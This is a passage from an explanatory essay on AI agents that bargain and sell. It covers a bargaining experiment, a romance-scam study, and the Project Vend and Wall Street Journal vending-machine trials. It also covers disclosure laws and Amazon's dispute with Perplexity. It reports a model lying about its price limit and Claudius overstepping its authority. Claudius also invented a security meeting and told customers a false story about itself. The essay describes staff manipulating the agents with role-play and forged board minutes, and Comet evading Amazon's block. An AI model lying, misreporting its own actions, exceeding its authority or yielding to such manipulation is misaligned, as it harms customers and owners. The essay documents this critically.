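The "AI" players earned about 18% less than the "human" players. They would have earned about 4 pence more a round if they had been included as often as the "human" players, at their own average payoff, and about 10 pence more if they had been paid as well as the "human" players when included. Godazgar and colleagues attribute 71% of the gap to worse terms rather than to exclusion. Earlier experiments with the same game found the opposite for women, who earned less mainly because the other players left them out.

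The difference appeared from the first offer. Players whom the others saw as human, and who faced one "human" and one "AI", offered 3.33 points to the "human" and 2.39 to the "AI". The gap persisted in deals that all three players accepted, and it did not clearly shrink over the ten rounds. In deals between two players, however, people kept 5.37 points when their partner was an "AI" and 5.26 when their partner was a "human", a difference that could be due to chance.

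Mutzner and Yasseri had found that an AI label made no detectable difference when people paid into a shared pot and saw only the group's total. Here, players could see what each person was getting, so they could treat the "AI" differently.

Some participants read that the AI acted for itself, and others that it acted on behalf of a human. The gap was £0.160 a round in the first case and £0.148 in the second. The researchers found no clear sign that people were gentler when a human would bear the loss, though they couldn't quite rule out a modest effect, and the human in the description was anonymous. Still, someone who sends an AI agent to bargain for them can't count on the other side to consider the person behind it.

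People played every part in the experiment, so the penalty can't be a response to how AI bargains, and the results don't show how people would fare against a real language model, which can argue, flatter and bluff.

### When people don't know, or trust too much

People who don't know that they are talking to a language model may trust it more than they would a person. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) studied romance scams, in which a stranger builds up an online relationship before asking for money. For seven days, 22 participants exchanged messages with two partners, one a human and the other a language model instructed never to reveal that it was one. Both partners followed the same instructions for building trust, and participants trusted the model markedly more. When the researchers disclosed that one partner had been a model, 20 of the 22 correctly identified which. They had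 apparently seen enough to tell the two apart, but hadn't been looking for a machine. The study was small and didn't involve negotiating a price, but sellers also profit from their customers' trust.

*Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) had language models bargain with each other, each with a private reservation price, the limit beyond which it should not trade. In one transcript, Claude Opus 4.7 lied outright about its limit while haggling over white sandwich bread. Human hagglers also lie about their limits, and experienced buyers discount what they hear, but a buyer who assumes that a polite AI agent is telling the truth is easier to fool.

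*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) did have human customers deal with language-model sellers of expert services, where the seller knows better than the customer what the customer needs, as with a car repair. But the researchers collected the models' prices and decisions in advance, so customers could choose which seller to approach but could not negotiate the price. None of these experiments recorded a price that a person had negotiated with a real language model, and the best accounts of such bargaining come from two office shops.

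### The shopkeeper in Anthropic's office

In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic let a version of its model Claude, nicknamed Claudius, run a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. The shop was a little fridge, some baskets and an iPad for checkout. Anthropic's partner, Andon Labs, supplied the hardware and people to restock the shelves. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack. The customers were Anthropic employees, who knew it was an AI and, according to Anthropic, immediately tried to get it to misbehave.

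Claudius refused requests for harmful substances but gave in when people asked for lower prices. Employees talked it into numerous discount codes, which others then used to argue down prices it had already quoted. It also gave some items away, from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. The cubes began as one employee's joke and became popular. Claudius quoted prices for them without checking what they cost, then sold them at a loss, which caused the steepest fall in the shop's value.

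Anthropic suspected that training Claude as a helpful assistant had made it far too willing to agree. The owner could correct this without endangering anyone, as with the trading robot in Oslo.

For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models and gave Claudius better tools. It could always see what it had paid for its stock and could take payment before ordering an item. Its new instructions required it to research prices and delivery times before answering a request. Customers faced higher prices and longer waits, but the business rarely lost money in a week. Anthropic counted these procedures among its most effective changes.

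A second agent, named Seymour Cash, became chief executive and had to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but Cash also tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits. On a $20 item, a 10% discount costs the shop $2, while a refund costs $20. Cash turned down more than 100 requests for leniency towards customers and approved about eight times as many. Anthropic concluded that the shop may have started to make money in spite of its chief executive. Cash ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots, so it was a weak check on Claudius's mistakes.

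Prompts and procedures reduced the discounts, but they also fell partly because customers grew tired of pressing for deals and moved on to other tricks. Anthropic went to a newspaper to find people who weren't tired of haggling.

### Forged minutes in a newsroom

In November 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* installed its own Claudius. Joanna Stern, who stocked the machine, described the next three weeks in an article that To Vima also published. The first version ran on the older model from Anthropic's first phase. It followed its rules while only a handful of people could message it, but began to break them once nearly 70 journalists could.

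Katherine Long, an investigations reporter, spent more than 140 messages persuading Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962. Claudius then announced a free-for-all, which was supposed to last a day. Rob Barry, the paper's director of data journalism, needed much less effort. He told Claudius that it was breaking a company rule, which he had made up, and demanded that it stop charging. Claudius set every price to zero. Around then, someone also talked it into buying a PlayStation 5 for "marketing purposes". It bought a live fish and some wine too, and gave everything away. It was soon more than $1,000 in the red, although the paper later returned the PlayStation.

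The second version had a newer model and Seymour Cash in charge. For a while it turned down price cuts and special orders. Long then produced a document purporting to show that the business existed to bring "fun, joy and excitement" to the newsroom, and forged minutes in which a board suspended Cash's powers and all sales for profit. Claudius passed these on to Cash, who accepted them after the two discussed them, and everything was free again.

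The tools that had helped in San Francisco did not protect the shop here. An agent that can see what an item cost is less likely to sell it at a loss by accident, but forged minutes had convinced Claudius and Cash that the shop was no longer supposed to make a profit. A minimum price set in the checkout software, which no conversation could change, would have kept prices above zero even after the agents believed the forgery.

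Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius may have unravelled because too much text had built up in its context window, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once. The head of Anthropic's testing team also said that this model had fewer safeguards than the ones Anthropic's customers use. Both shops invited people to try to exploit them, with little money at stake, and the losses fell on a company that wanted to see what would happen. The results show which tricks worked on models from 2025, but not how often ordinary customers would try them or whether they would work on newer models.

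### What people expect of a clerk

Customers usually assume that a clerk who offers something has the authority to offer it. When an Anthropic employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that employee as a security officer at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage, though it had no authority to hire anyone. Cash was ready to sign a contract fixing the price of 400 pounds of onions for January, until another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. In both cases someone caught the mistake during the conversation. A customer who had relied on such an offer would have had to find out whether the company would honour it.

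Claudius was also unsure who had authority over it. During a vote on a name for the new chief executive, one employee claimed, without evidence, that their whole part of the organisation had voted for "Big Dawg". Claudius believed this, and after a further suggestion it announced that a staff member named Mihir had become the actual chief executive. A new shop assistant might also believe a forged memo, but would probably check with a manager before acting on it.

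An agent's memory fails in a less obvious way. One employee asked Claudius why it gave staff 25% off when 99% of its customers were staff. Claudius called this an excellent point and announced a plan to abolish discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. If a person had announced this plan, customers would have known what to expect the next week. Claudius relied on notes because the shop's full history was too long for the model to process at once, so what it said one day might not affect what it did a few days later.

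People also expect someone who is good at one part of a job to manage the easier parts. Claudius quickly found two suppliers of a Dutch chocolate milk that an employee had requested, but for a time it told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist. When someone offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, it said only that it would keep the request in mind. In the newsroom, Stern found a colleague searching beside the machine for cash that Claudius said it had left there. The colleague had no reason to suspect that this message was less reliable than the others.

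Another reason most people don't invent stories about themselves is that they would be embarrassed if caught. A clerk who did so would have to face the same customers the next day. On 1 April 2025, Claudius told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff. Its notes then recorded a meeting that never took place, in which security said someone had modified it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. It repeated this story to its customers and went back to work.

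Shame normally restrains customers. Few people would ask a human shopkeeper for free goods day after day. In laboratory games, Americans felt less guilty about exploiting an AI than about exploiting a person. Anthropic's employees seem to have stopped asking Claudius, an AI shopkeeper, for discounts out of boredom rather than shame.

### Who must disclose, and when

Anthropic had not told its AI agent Claudius to pose as a person, and its customers knew it was an AI. But if an AI agent can make false claims about itself unprompted, customers can't rely only on what it tells them. Legislators have placed the duty to disclose on the companies that build or use such agents.

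Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design them so that people are clearly informed, by the first interaction at the latest, that they are dealing with AI. This does not apply if the fact would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person in the circumstances. The article also exempts systems that the law authorises for detecting or prosecuting crimes, unless the public uses them to report a crime. A voice like Duplex's would need a disclosure, but an agent like Claudius probably would not, because the staff it dealt with all knew about the experiment.

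The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for this duty. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments proposed in November 2025, would allow extra time for a different duty in the same article, marking AI-generated content.

California's bot disclosure law, in force since July 2019, applies only to bots used to promote a sale or influence a vote. It forbids using such a bot online to mislead people in California about its artificial identity with the aim of deceiving them about the content of the communication. Anyone who clearly and conspicuously discloses the bot is not liable. The law covers automated online accounts, so phone calls like those made by Google's Duplex seem to fall outside it. A company that never intended to deceive anyone can also argue that it had no duty to disclose the bot.

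Two newer state laws differ on whether a business must disclose its use of AI without being asked. Under Utah's law, as amended in 2025, a business that uses generative AI to deal with a consumer must disclose this if the consumer clearly asks. Members of licensed professions must disclose it without being asked, but only in high-risk interactions, such as those involving sensitive personal data and significant advice. Maine's 2025 law applies even if the consumer doesn't ask. It bars businesses from using a chatbot in a way that could mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking it is human, unless they give clear notice.

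Under Utah's rule, companies must disclose an AI agent when a customer asks, but they don't have to announce it unprompted, which could reduce sales. The rule therefore helps only customers who are already suspicious. Nearly all participants in the romance-scam study could identify the model once they knew there was one, but a rule like Utah's would not have prompted them to ask.

### Amazon against Perplexity

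These laws typically deal with a company's bot and a customer who may not recognise it. In Amazon's dispute with the AI company Perplexity, the customer sends the AI agent, and the shop wants to know about it. Perplexity's browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can log into a user's Amazon account, look for products and buy them.

Browsers normally identify themselves to websites, and Amazon alleges that Perplexity's Comet identifies itself as Google Chrome. According to Kaba (2025), *Demand to Cease and Desist*, a letter from Amazon's lawyer, Amazon noticed the assistant in August 2025 and asked Perplexity to identify it, but Perplexity refused. The letter says that Amazon then blocked Comet, and that within 24 hours Perplexity had released a version that got around the block. It demanded that Perplexity identify its agents and respect Amazon's decisions about them.

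Amazon gives several reasons. Agents can act inside customers' password-protected accounts, according to the complaint quoted by Educated Guesswork, and Amazon wants to be able to watch for risks. Kaba cites reports that Comet is vulnerable to phishing, scams and hidden instructions that could make it hand over data. He adds that Comet may miss the best price or delivery option. In a public statement, Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps and online travel agencies, which deal openly with restaurants and airlines.

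According to Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall*, Perplexity answers that an agent has the same permissions as its user, and accuses Amazon of gatekeeping. Amazon has its own shopping assistant, Rufus, so it may have commercial reasons to keep others out. Perplexity's argument treats Comet more like a friend whom a customer sends to the shop with a list and a credit card than like a delivery company that takes orders from thousands of people. The friend doesn't have to announce that they are shopping for someone else, but the delivery company usually needs an agreement with the restaurant.

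Amazon wants Perplexity's agent to identify itself partly so that Amazon can turn it away. This gives Perplexity a stronger reason to hide the agent than the sales bot's owners had. The sales bot lost most of its customers when it disclosed that it was a bot, but a shopping agent can't buy anything from a shop that turns it away.

Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. In March 2026 it won a preliminary injunction to keep Comet's assistant off its site, but court stays prevented the order from taking effect (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026, *Who's Really at the Keyboard?*). The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, threw out the injunction on 4 August.

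McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, explains the court's reasoning. The hacking law punishes a person who accesses a computer without authorisation. On the evidence so far, the judges thought that Comet's users, not Perplexity, were accessing Amazon's computers. The assistant, however advanced, "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The judges also worried that Amazon's theory could make ordinary people criminals for using an agent. The digital rights group EFF, which had filed a brief making the same point about access, welcomed the decision.

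The judges limited the ruling to the meaning of "access" in this case and left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, so it doesn't establish that shopping agents may hide what they are. They added in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. On 10 September the court left its ruling in place, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported.

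On 20 September, Amazon began to block Muse, an AI assistant from Meta, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the sites where Muse could shop. Users who sent Muse to Amazon saw a notice that an "unauthorized AI agent" was violating conditions that Amazon's customers had agreed to. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon also says Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta said when it launched Muse that the assistant can't see people's passwords.

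The next day, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from its own servers contradicted. According to Constantin, both this complaint and the block on Muse rely on contract law rather than hacking law.

Eric Goldman, a law professor who added comments to McCarthy's article, asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against Perplexity's users, since the court regards them as the ones who enter the site. The users accepted Amazon's terms when they opened their accounts, but Perplexity decides how Comet identifies itself to Amazon, and few users are likely to know how it does so.
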